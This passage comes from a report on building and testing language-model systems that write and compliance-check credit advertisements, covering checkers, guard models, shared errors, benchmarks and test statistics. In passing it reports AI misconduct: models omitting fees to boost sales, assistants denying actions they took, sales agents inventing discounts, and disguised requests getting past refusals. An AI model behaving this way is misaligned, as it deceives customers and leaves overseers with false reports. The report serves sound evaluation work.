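If the lender keeps clicks and sales out of the generator's training data and prompts, the generator has no way to learn that omitting the fee increases them. Some errors will remain, since El and Zou's models wrote some deceptive pitches even without such training. The lender also has to keep commercial instructions out of the prompt, because those alone changed the recommendations in Wu and colleagues' tests. Adding an instruction to counter them is an unreliable substitute. Telling GPT-4o to consider only the customer reduced its sponsored recommendations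 from 45% to 26% in Maier and colleagues' tests, but Wu and colleagues found that similar instructions often pushed the rate above 90% for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini.

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) proposes a partial separation, in which the assistant fetches the sponsor's content through a separate channel and a check confirms that the reply represents it faithfully. But it also suggests rewarding the model according to how users react to the advertisements, which would bring back the pressure to sell.

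The largest measured effect came when users asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. The ten open-weight models that Maier and colleagues tested then chose the sponsored flight 1.0% of the time, down from 46.9%. Few borrowers will think to ask, but a loan comparison service could use code to put the table at the top of every answer, listing each loan's APR, fees and total repayable. The researchers did not test this on payday loans, where a table of lenders might not help someone who shouldn't borrow at all.

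## Checking each text before it is published

Even a generator that never learns which headlines sell will sometimes leave out an APR or advertise a term the customer can't get. The last safeguard before publication is a *checker*, meaning any person, program or model that decides whether a text breaks a requirement. Code can check the figures, but language models do much of the remaining checking. Whether a lender can rely on them depends on how many unlawful texts they miss and how many lawful ones they block.

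### A bank's workflow for marketing emails

The closest published system comes from the American bank Capital One. Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026) describe it in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*. Checking an email against all 460 of their marketing requirements would take 460 calls to a model, so the first of two stages picks out the requirements that might apply. For each of these, the second stage asks a small language model whether the email breaks the requirement and why.

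The first stage uses an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software compares the email's list with each requirement's list and keeps the 50 closest requirements. After fine-tuning, those 50 included 89% of the relevant requirements on average. If ten requirements apply to an email, the first stage would drop about one of them.

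The true loss may be larger. A Llama model, rather than a lawyer, labeled which requirements were relevant, and only from the 100 that the embedding model had ranked closest to each email before fine-tuning. A requirement that applied to an email but ranked 150th counted as irrelevant, so missing it did not lower the score. Implied triggers are especially likely to be left out this way, because an email that says a card "costs nothing to keep in your wallet" may not rank close to a rule about annual fees.

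To create training emails for the second stage, the team had a language model rewrite each email to break one specified requirement while changing as little else as possible. The model then explained the violation, confirmed that it was there, and repaired the email to produce a compliant version. Because the two versions are so alike, a checker can't succeed by noticing differences in style. But if the model misinterpreted a requirement, the labels contain the same error. The test set contained 2,162 violations and the same number of non-violations.

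The team trained two versions of Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, both very small by current standards. Some variants learned by imitating example answers. Others learned through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The team rewarded answers for following the answer format, reaching the right verdict, and giving an explanation that shared wording with the reference.

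In the larger model's results below, *recall* is the share of real violations that the checker flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are real violations. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

| Training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers, verdict only | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.357 |
| Example answers with reasoning | 0.522 | 0.534 | 0.345 |
| Rewards for format and verdict | 0.547 | 0.561 | 0.432 |
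| Rewards for format, verdict and wording | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.741 |
| Rewards for format and wording | 0.665 | 0.644 | 0.740 |

(All three reward rows are for models that wrote out their reasoning first.)

Oddly, the best version got no direct reward for being right. Purpura and colleagues suspect that a whole explanation gives the model more to learn from than a single "true" or "false". The smaller model never did noticeably better than guessing. One version of it reached a recall of 0.92, but only by flagging nearly every email, including more than 90% of the compliant ones.

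When the team could not read a model's answer, it counted the answer as "no violation". About 5% of the best model's answers did not follow the required format. For the model trained on example answers with reasoning, 63% did not, so its low recall may partly reflect bad formatting. In a live system, this default would publish texts whose check gave no readable answer, so a lender should hold those texts instead.

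A bank could probably do much better today with a stronger model. Purpura and colleagues themselves intend the workflow for use under human supervision.

### Why most flags can be false

Half the cases in that test were violations, but most real marketing emails comply with most requirements. The difference changes what a flag is worth. On a balanced test, precision and recall together determine how often the checker flags a compliant case:

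```
false-alarm rate = 0.740 × (1 − 0.644) / 0.644 = 0.41
```

Now suppose the bank checks 1,000 pairs of a text and a requirement, and 50 of them are violations:

```
violations caught         50 × 0.74  =  37
violations missed         50 − 37    =  13
compliant pairs flagged  950 × 0.41  = 390

share of flags that are right = 37 / (37 + 390) = 9%
```

The model is the same one that had a precision of 64% in the test. Only the proportion of violations has changed.

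The first stage also misses some violations. If it drops violated requirements as often as other relevant ones, five or six of the 50 never reach the checker. The checker then catches about 33 of the 50, and the other 17 or so get through.

At 50 requirements per email, 1,000 pairs come from 20 emails. A reviewer would receive about 21 flags per email, nearly all wrong, and would save time by ignoring them and reading the email. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, because the test used only relevant requirements and many of the 50 have little to do with the email. A checker should dismiss a mortgage rule more easily when the email is about a savings account.

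The problem gets worse as the generator improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 pairs are violations, the checker makes about 7 correct flags and 406 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Reviewers who see that many false alarms will soon stop reading the flagged pairs carefully.

### A guard trained on financial regulations

A *guard model* is trained to label requests or replies as allowed or not allowed. Most guard models learn a fixed list of general harms, which seldom includes a missing APR. *FinGuard* instead uses a list derived from financial regulation. A large model extracted specific prohibitions from the 3,120 Chinese documents, software grouped similar ones, and three senior financial experts corrected the groups. The final list has 35 types of violation, including "misleading marketing".

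The developers then generated requests and replies of each type and set some aside as a test. Three experts labelled these independently and at first agreed on 86.9% of them. After discussion they discarded 30 cases, which left 1,020 request-reply pairs. Only about 30 of these concern misleading marketing.

FinGuard first learned from labelled examples and then trained by *self-play*, in which the same model both invents requests and classifies them. The reward for inventing a request is highest when the model classifies it correctly about half the time, which keeps the requests difficult. The developers used self-play only for requests because they had no reliable way to label newly invented replies.

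The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The last row is a calculation for an imaginary program that flags everything.

| Checker | Requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| FinGuard without self-play | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Flags everything | 84.4 | 47.2 |

On requests, GPT-5.1 scored below the program that flags everything. That is possible because 73% of the requests were violations, so flagging every request was right most of the time. FinGuard has a large lead on replies, where the scores are more informative because only 31% were violations.

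For advertising, the most relevant cases are harmless requests that get unlawful replies. For example, a manager might ask for a short, friendly email about a credit card, and the generator might omit the 3% fee. Only 2.9% of the pairs, about 30, were of this kind. Roughly nine in ten of the unlawful replies followed an improper request, which was itself a strong sign that the reply was unlawful. The guard's score of 85.4 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle ordinary marketing requests.

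After FinGuard trained on institutions' own policy documents, its F1 score on those policies rose from 68.4 to 93.6. All 100 test requests were violations, so no flag could be wrong and the score depended only on how many it flagged. The scores imply that FinGuard flagged 52 requests before the extra training and 88 after it. A program that flagged every request would have scored 100. The training may have taught FinGuard the new policies or just made it more likely to flag any request, and this test cannot distinguish the two.

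### Guards that read a written policy

Other guards read a written policy along with the text, so the lender can give them the current rows from its store of dated rules instead of retraining them.

In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained such a guard on policies of 1 to 100 rules. The cases were records of AI agents at work, such as an agent sending a document, each paired with the policy that applied. They tested the guard on 1,000 cases of their own and on DynaBench, an older set of conversations with rules such as "Never use emojis". About half the cases in each test were violations. The table converts the results to 1,000 cases with 50 violations, as in the Capital One example.

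| Checker and test | Caught | Missed | Compliant cases flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One's best model, own test | 37 | 13 | 390 | 9% |
| AdaGuard, own test | 41 | 9 | 30 | 57% |
| AdaGuard, DynaBench | 37 | 13 | 203 | 16% |
| GPT-5.2, AdaGuard's test | 47 | 3 | 395 | 11% |
| GPT-5.2, DynaBench | 37 | 13 | 86 | 30% |

AdaGuard's false-alarm rate was 3% on its developers' test and 21% on DynaBench, while GPT-5.2's fell from 42% to 9% between the same two tests. A lender therefore can't predict a checker's false-alarm rate on credit offers from its score on somebody else's rules, and has to measure that rate on its own texts.

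Exceptions also make checking harder. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. In the first, each rule stands alone. The second adds exceptions and conditions, like those in Regulation Z, that can change whether another rule is broken. The third restates everything in invented terms, so that models cannot rely on familiar ideas of what is unsafe. A checker succeeds only if it names exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

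| Checker | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The conversations broke about six rules each, so these tests are much harder than deciding whether one email lacks an APR. The improvement in the second column is more useful to a lender. Asking about one rule at a time, and supplying the other rules that affected it, raised the guard's score from 2.0% to 42.3% and helped GPT-5.5 too. A lender's specification already links each requirement to its exceptions, so code can send them to the checker together.

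Zhang and colleagues also looked at why models failed. When the rules were separate, a common mistake was to match keywords without checking what the sentence meant, for example by treating a denial as an endorsement. When the rules had exceptions, models often applied an exception because a single phrase seemed to fit, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out. Both mistakes are likely in credit advertising, because its rules have many exceptions and the effect of a denial depends on the type of credit.

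### Whether the checker uses the rule at all

A checker can score well without reading the rule, because many violations are recognizable from their wording alone. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues tested this in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) by deleting the rule or replacing it with an unrelated one, and the checkers' accuracy hardly changed. Some of those checkers never receive a written rule, so their failure is unsurprising.

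One guard in the audit does take a policy as input. *LPG* (2026) tested it on policies that averaged 13.8 items and had as many as 91. Sadhu and colleagues gave it cases that broke a rule, then replaced the rule with one that permitted the same conduct. The guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, though it cited the correct clause more than 90% of the time. A correct citation in a checker's report is therefore weak evidence that the checker applied the clause.

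To rule out shortcuts, the researchers built 200 sets of two rules and two situations. In each set, one situation violated the first rule and complied with the second, and the other situation did the opposite. For example, records kept for 30 days would violate "Keep records for at least 90 days" but comply with "Keep records for at most 90 days", and the results would be reversed for records kept for 400 days. A checker that looked only at the rule or only at the situation could do no better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LPG scored 0.535. A general model with 8 billion weights scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately and 0.849 when it could reason step by step.

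The last figure comes from only 40 of the 200 sets and one prompt, so its exact size is uncertain, but GPT-5.2 also improved with reasoning in the banking test. Rule blindness is mainly a danger with fast, cheap guards, which are the ones a lender would most like to run on every chat reply.

*SingGuard* (2026) reports a related weakness. The best version of its guard classified 72% of cases correctly when the supplied policy permitted something that guards normally forbid, but only 57% when the policy forbade something normally allowed. New duties in credit advertising are of the second kind. For example, an EU advertisement without the borrowing warning looks normal, and a guard can tell that it is unlawful only from the supplied rule.

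Credit advertising law is convenient for testing a checker in this way. "15% APR" alone is lawful in an advertisement for a car loan but unlawful in one for a credit card, so a checker that gives both advertisements the same verdict is not using the rule.

General guards may also need a new threshold, the score above which they flag a text. At their original settings, the general guards in Sadhu and colleagues' audit caught only 8% to 22% of regulatory violations. After the researchers reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs, Qwen3Guard's F1 score rose from 0.16 to 0.80. Resetting the threshold takes very little effort, but the guard still doesn't check the text against the rule itself.

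### General models as compliance judges

Banks are also trying general models to check compliance. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes an Erste Bank prototype that extracts rules from the bank's lending policies and checks corporate loan applications against them.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging results. A model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for imaginary AI systems, and three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for compliance with an article of the EU's AI Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were within one point of the experts' median on all but seven excerpts. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.863 and GPT-5 scored 0.849.

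Some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and fewer than 2% lower. Asking GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" made it less lenient but also less accurate overall.

The test may also be easier than it looks. Sadhu and colleagues found that a simple word-counting program with no access to the law could separate compliant from non-compliant excerpts almost perfectly, scoring 0.957 where chance is 0.5. They found the same for DynaBench, with a score of 0.982. When a model writes the test cases, its choice of words often reveals the answer. A model that judges such cases well might still misjudge a short advertisement whose only fault is a missing number.

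Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) made the violations harder to spot in *CompliBench*. They simulated 318 customer service conversations in which the agent followed some deliberately altered instructions. To choose the alterations, they searched for ones that changed the agent's behaviour but escaped a model acting as compliance judge. The models under test had to name the guideline that applied to each turn and decide whether the agent had broken it. The results below are for the insurance conversations, which are the closest to credit.

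| Judge | Violations noticed | Conversations with every turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9% | 28.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 86.6% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 30.0% |

The scores in the second column are so low partly because a conversation had about 18 turns and a single error made the whole conversation count as wrong. A judge also lost the point if it correctly found no violation but named the wrong guideline. The fine-tuned model is small and was trained only on airline conversations, so a lender might get good results from a specialised judge that is cheap enough to run on every text.

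GPT-5 sometimes marked compliant turns as violations, for instance because the wording wasn't exact, even though the guideline allowed a paraphrase. It also accepted violations that merely resembled what the guideline required. A checker that made the same mistakes on credit offers would reject a correct but unusually worded disclosure and accept "interest from 14.99%" as a statement of the APR.

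All these models predate the current GPT, Claude and Gemini, which probably judge better. But a language model isn't always the best tool. In the simulation by Luo and colleagues, the strongest language model was worse at detecting market manipulation than a conventional classifier trained on the same kind of evidence.

### Dividing the work between code, models and people

No published study appears to have compared how well code, models and people check credit offers. The division of work below is therefore a judgement based on the enforcement cases and tests above.

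| Error | Code | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing disclosure | Reliable once it knows a trigger is present | Can recognise unusual triggers, such as "less than $10 a day" | Slow, and often unaware that a phrase is a trigger |
| False figure | Best choice, if the product data are right | Adds little to code | May overlook one wrong digit |
| Unavailable term | Works if it has the eligibility data | Can spot a contradiction within the text | Can ask whether staff have set up the offer |
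| Misleading impression | Catches only phrases that somebody has already banned | Useful for narrow questions | Should decide doubtful cases |
| Discouraging statement | Catches only obvious phrases | Probably good at clear cases | Should decide doubtful cases |

This arrangement also reduces false alarms. If code has already confirmed that an email contains the right APR, the lender does not need a model to check it, and each model check the lender skips removes a chance of a wrong flag. The model's main task in the first row is to find triggers. A false alarm there may do little harm, because code can respond by adding the disclosures, at least for American credit cards.

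A person needs to review any flag for a misleading impression, but people make mistakes too. FinGuard's three experts initially disagreed on about one case in eight, even with written guidelines and plenty of time.

There is some evidence that people and models work well together. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes a system that looks for gaps between new regulations and a financial institution's policies. The institution ran the system alongside its manual process for four months, covering 9,847 regulatory updates. The system found 24 real gaps that the manual process had not yet flagged, and its developers estimated its recall at 96.0% and its precision at 90.7%. In a trial with 12 analysts, the time per update fell from 47 minutes to 15. The recall estimate counts only the missed gaps that somebody later discovered, so the true figure could be lower.

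Analysts overrode the system 11.4% of the time at the start of the four months and 6.1% at the end. The system's measured precision rose over the same period, which may explain the change. But people also question a tool less once they trust it. A lender could check for this by occasionally giving reviewers a text it knows is unlawful, with a note from the checker approving it.

The checker's explanation needs as much care as its verdict. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025), two students trained in the subject annotated models' explanations of whether posts were undisclosed advertisements, and the researchers used these annotations to draw up a taxonomy of common errors in the models' legal reasoning. A reviewer with hundreds of flags to clear may read only the explanation, so a confident misstatement of the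 rule could lead them to the wrong decision even when they have the flagged text in front of them.

### Mistakes that the generator and checker share

The calculations so far hold only if the checker's misses are unrelated to the generator's mistakes, which is unlikely if both are language models. Suppose a generator gets 500 of 50,000 card emails wrong, and the checker catches 90% of violations in tests. If its misses are random, 50 unlawful emails go out. Now suppose 300 of the 500 are wrong because both models classify "No annual fee" as needing no disclosures, on the grounds that it denies a charge. The checker catches none of those and 180 of the other 200, so 320 go out.

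The checker's test results might not reveal this, because the violations in the Capital One and CompliBench data came from models that were told to break rules. A model without such instructions breaks a rule mostly when it doesn't notice the problem, and a similar model is likely to miss it too.

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a checker from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture, which supports choosing another company's model. But it also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), that analysis covered over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

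Studies of models as judges give less support for switching to another company's model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. If eight of ten judges approve an advertisement, their votes may amount to far fewer than eight independent opinions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. Using different model families made their errors less correlated but did not eliminate cases in which both models accept a false claim and reject the true one. Because the models agree in those cases, looking for disagreement cannot detect them.

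Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with *decision models*, which return probabilities instead of written answers. The language models made nearly all of the same errors that one decision model had made confidently, even at higher effort settings.

A second review by the same model still has some value. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two such reviews shared only 52.2% of their combined findings, so the second often found something new. A second review helps most with careless omissions and least with a misconception that recurs in every review.

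A lender can do more about shared misconceptions by changing the information it gives the checker. For the card email, it can provide the product data and the sentence from the CFPB's commentary under which saying that a card has no annual fee still triggers disclosures, but leave out the generator's reasons for its wording. Code that flags any mention of an annual fee, including a denial, would catch all 300 emails. For phrases that nobody has put into code, the lender needs people to read some of the texts that the checker *passed*, because reviewers who see only flagged texts can't find out what it misses.

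## Testing the whole system before launch

A lender has to test its finished system, including the generator, the store of dated rules, the coded templates and the checker, to learn how often an unlawful offer gets through. It can't work this out by multiplying the error rates of the parts, because the generator and the checker often make the same mistakes. The lender can start with published benchmarks, although Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* (2026) concludes that frameworks for evaluating AI "remain limited and incomplete".

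### What finance benchmarks measure

Finance benchmarks mostly test whether a model refuses to help with financial crime and whether it knows the rules. Writing an offer that complies with those rules is a third, separate ability.

*FinSafetyBench* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models refuse improper financial requests. It contains 1,881 requests in English and Chinese, drawn from court judgments, ethics exam material and older datasets. They cover 14 categories, including money laundering, bribery and harming customers' interests. The team tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The five general-purpose models refused nearly all the plain requests. When the team disguised the requests, the average success rate for English requests about financial crime ranged from 32% against Llama 3 to 94% against Mistral Small.

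The good result on plain requests is partly due to how the requests were chosen. Hou and colleagues kept only those that Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models they tested, consistently refused. The tests also don't cover a request for a friendly email about a card with no annual fee, because such a request is not a crime. *FinGuard* points out that refusal tests in finance also tend to give an overall safety rating without identifying the type of violation. *FinRegGuard* draws on 75 US regulatory documents, but it tests whether small models can detect attempts to evade the rules, not whether they follow the rules in their own writing.

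CNFinBench, introduced in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), is broader. Its 2026 version has 29 tasks and results for 22 models. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Financial compliance task | Refusing single harmful requests | Holding out over four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 98.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 71.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5 | 52.4 | 99.9 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.2 | 82.7 | 57.0 |

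(The last two columns are for requests about the security of financial applications. Each column has its own scoring method, so only comparisons within a column are safe.)

GPT-5 was almost perfect at refusing single requests but ranked only third of these four models on the compliance task. Models in that task tended to use regulatory terms correctly but state a vague goal where the law sets a specific duty. A credit offer with the same fault would say "terms apply" and leave out the APR. These models are now old, and current ones would surely score higher.

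Other tests measure only knowledge. *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge at COLING 2025* (2024) describes a contest with nine tasks, in areas such as retrieving information and passing professional certification exams.

A model with a good knowledge score may not do well at related work. *FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 model configurations on 9,742 Chinese-language items, covering 42 families of knowledge questions and 11 review tasks, such as extracting facts from a record or choosing the legal provision that applies. The average rank correlation between review tasks was only 0.42, where 1 means the models ranked in the same order and 0 means no relation. This suggests that one general ability does not explain the results.

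The model with the best knowledge score scored as high as any other model on two of the tasks, but 18 points below the best model on information extraction. Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K3 differed by only 0.01 points on knowledge but by 14 points on choosing the right provision. None of the 11 tasks involves writing an advertisement, so nobody knows how well any of these scores would predict performance at that. Zhong and colleagues ran each item only once, so we can't tell from their results whether a model would give the same answer twice.

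Combining many public benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes how a researcher at Commonwealth Bank of Australia mapped 452 of them to areas of banking. Each benchmark's weight is the product of three scores: how well it separates the best models, how many models have been tested on it, and how recent those models are. A benchmark that separates models very well but has been used on few of them might get a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. Hudson acknowledges that specialised compliance tests lose influence this way.

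### Knowing a rule and acting on it

Even a model that answers every question about the rules correctly may break them in a sales conversation. In *R2A-Sales*, Qin and Zhao (2026) paired each question about a rule with a sales conversation governed by the same rule. The rules were invented, though some concerned prices and fees, and all the items were in Chinese. Eight models gave compliant answers to between 89.9% and 99.1% of the questions, but only 3.0% to 17.3% of their conversations met the standard.

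The size of that gap is misleading because a model that broke no rule still failed if the conversation didn't reach a safe ending within six turns. Several of the models were also small or old. Still, GPT-5 mini provides an informative example. It correctly separated a confirmed tuition price from fees that nobody had verified, but in the matching conversation it offered again to check the list of fees after the customer asked it to stop selling.

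No public benchmark appears to test whether models write lawful credit offers under US, UK or EU advertising rules. The nearest equivalent is the "insurance copywriting compliance" score in *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025), on which the best model got 83.18 points and the worst 46.83. General models, for example, promised payment as soon as a customer had a diagnosis and ignored the policy's exclusions. This resembles advertising "$299 a month" without the other terms, but insurance rules have no APR or list of trigger terms, so a lender has to build its own test.

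### Building the missing test

The test should cover the system customers will use, with its real prompts, product data, filters and checker. The best evidence for this is *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), which simulated a bank assistant under rules paraphrased from EU law on consumer credit, payments and other subjects. Four open models each handled 156 cases in five *harnesses*, the software that decides what a model sees and can do. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy. It ranked first of the four models in one of these harnesses and last in the other.

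Huyut also shows that an easy test can overstate how well a system works. In a first pilot, with single questions and a short policy, the assistants handled 97% to 100% of cases correctly. The main study used a longer manual, calendar dates and customers who pushed back, and the rate fell to between 87% and 92%. Most of the failures involved counting days. The assistants correctly handled only about two thirds of the cases on the 14-day right to withdraw from a loan, and the reviewer didn't help, probably because it miscounted too. A credit offer with a promotional rate needs similar date arithmetic, which is a good reason to do the calculation in code.

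The lender can take its cases from the five types of error in the enforcement record.

| Error | Test case | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Missing disclosure | A manager asks for a six-word banner about the $299 payment | The banner links to a complete table of terms |
| False figure | The product file has two loans with similar names, or lacks a fee | It uses the right loan, or asks for the fee |
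| Unavailable term | A customer in Nevada asks about a loan sold only in California | It doesn't offer that loan |
| Misleading impression | A manager wants "No money down", but $500 is due at signing | It drops the claim or states the fee beside it |
| Discouraging statement | A 71-year-old asks about a 30-year mortgage | It gives the terms without suggesting that she won't qualify |

The false-figure case needs a matching test case in which the file is complete. Otherwise, a generator that always asks for the fee, even when the file includes it, would pass the test but annoy users. Zhong and colleagues replayed real financial reviews and found that most models recognised when the reviewer had needed more information far more often than when the reviewer had gone ahead.

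That is an example of a *minimal pair*, two cases that differ in one detail that changes the right answer. Huyut used sets of them, such as loans signed 5, 13, 14, 15 and 30 days earlier. For credit offers, most pairs can turn on one trigger term or one line of product data:

| First case | Second case | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| "Monthly payments to suit your needs" | "$299 a month" | The second needs the repayment terms and the APR |
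| "No downpayment" on a car loan | "5% down" | The second needs the repayment terms and the APR |
| Fixed rate | Variable rate | The second must say that the APR may increase |
| "15% APR" for a car loan | "15% APR" for a credit card | The second needs the other account terms |

The system should pass only if it gets both halves right. If it adds every disclosure to every text, it will be lawful in both cases in the United States, but the test will show that it adds unnecessary disclosures.

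The lender should then run each test case in every medium it uses. A system that handles "$299 a month" correctly in an email may drop the APR from a banner for lack of space, or read it too fast on the telephone. Someone has to listen to the voice recordings, because a transcript doesn't show speed or volume, and open the web pages on a phone and follow the links.

Chatbots and voice agents also need testing in long conversations with simulated customers who press them. One customer might keep repeating, "Just the monthly payment, please, not the small print." Another might start with a car loan and switch to a credit card, which changes the triggers, or ask for the offer in Spanish. A customer who haggles is also worth including, because *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) reports that sales agents sometimes invented discounts despite instructions to keep to their scripts.

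The effect of customer pressure seems to depend on the kind of pressure. In CNFinBench, where simulated users tried to manipulate the model, average violations rose by 159% in the second turn. In Huyut's study, customers were impatient and threatened to move their accounts, and violations rose from 8.8% to 9.7%, which could be chance. A lender should report results for impatient and manipulative customers separately, since it will meet many more impatient ones.

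The test also has to compare what the system said with what it did. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's study, the assistant took an action and then told the customer it hadn't. A chatbot could also say "I've added the full terms below" when the code that inserts them has failed. The lender therefore needs to save the page as the customer saw it, along with the system's log.

### Expert labels

For exact rules, the right answer should come from the product data and the specification. For broad standards, such as whether a headline misleads, at least two lawyers should label each text separately, without knowing what the checker decided.

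The lender should measure how often the lawyers agree, and simple percentages can exaggerate this. Suppose each lawyer marks 20% of 200 texts as misleading, and they agree on 180. They would agree on 68% by chance alone, because both would often answer "not misleading". *Cohen's kappa* measures the agreement beyond chance:

```
agreement by chance = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69
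```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, experts and model judges reached 0.74 on CNFinBench, and people and a model reached 0.78 when coding sales agents' behaviour in *Selling in the Wild* (2026). When the lawyers disagree about an exact rule, the specification is probably ambiguous and needs rewriting before the test continues.

### How many clean trials are enough

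Suppose the system passes 300 test cases without a failure. That sounds reassuring, but a system that fails once in 100 texts has a 5% chance of doing the same. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

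for p = 1 in 1,000:  n ≈ 3,000
```

Under the statistical *rule of three*, seeing no failures in *n* trials suggests a failure rate below about 3/*n*. Each failure raises the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

| Failures found | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

A system that is only slightly better than the target will usually fail a test that allows no failures. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, it has a 37% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 13,000.

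Rerunning the test until the system passes makes the result unreliable. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 texts passes 5% of the time, so ten attempts, each with new cases, give it a 40% chance of passing at least once. Reusing the old cases after a repair is worse, because the engineers have just fixed the system for those cases. The lender should keep one set of cases for development and a separate, private set for the launch decision.

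Trials also have to be independent, and variants of one case are not. Qin and Zhao warn that their 2,016 pairs come from only 42 underlying situations. Suppose a lender writes 300 situations and words each in ten ways. It has 3,000 texts, but if the system misunderstands a situation, it may fail all ten versions. A standard correction divides the number of texts by a factor that depends on how strongly results within a situation correlate:

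```
effective trials = 3,000 / (1 + 9 × correlation)

correlation 0:    3,000
correlation 0.5:    545
correlation 1:      300
```

With a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 clean texts show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 180.

The cases must also resemble real requests. If 2% of managers' requests contain an unusual phrase, and the system fails on 10% of those and never on the rest, its true failure rate is 0.2%. A test without unusual phrases would show a rate of 0%, and a test with them in half the cases would show 5%. Minimal pairs and awkward customers help find faults, but the lender should estimate the failure rate from a random sample of the requests it expects to receive.

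Finally, the lender needs a way to detect violations in the test results. If it used a checker that catches 74% of violations, as Capital One's model did, it would need about 4,050 trials with no detected violations instead of 3,000, even if the checker's misses were random. Lawyers reading 3,000 texts at three minutes each would need 150 hours. Code can check most of the exact rules, which leaves the lawyers fewer questions to answer about each text. Hudson lists cost and upkeep among the reasons banks struggle to run their own benchmarks on every new model, but a lender about to launch has only one or two systems to test.

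### Ten requirements at once

The test should count whole offers as well as individual requirements, because small failure rates multiply, as they did for the card emails. With ten requirements, each met 99% of the time, and independent errors:

```
0.99^10 = 0.904
```

If a test report showed that the system met each of ten requirements 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, nearly one offer in ten would still break a rule. The share of fully lawful offers would be 99% if the errors all fell on the same offers and 90% if they never coincided, so independence is close to the worst case. To make 99.9% of offers lawful under independence, the system would have to meet each requirement about 99.99% of the time.

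Errors add up over long conversations in the same way. A chatbot that makes a mistake in one out of every 1,000 turns will make at least one mistake in about 2% of 20-turn conversations.

### Consistency across repeats

A language model can answer a request correctly one time and wrongly the next, so a test that runs each case once can easily miss a fault. If a request produces an unlawful offer one time in six, a single run has a 17% chance of revealing it, and ten runs have an 84% chance.

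The best recent evidence on consistency comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four. The questions in a family need the same reasoning but differ in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The team used these answers to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each question in a family four times.

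The second measure is much stricter. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, its success rate on a single try is 83%. But only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those runs exclude the wrong answer, so its chance of four correct answers is 33%.

| Model | Single try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
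| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
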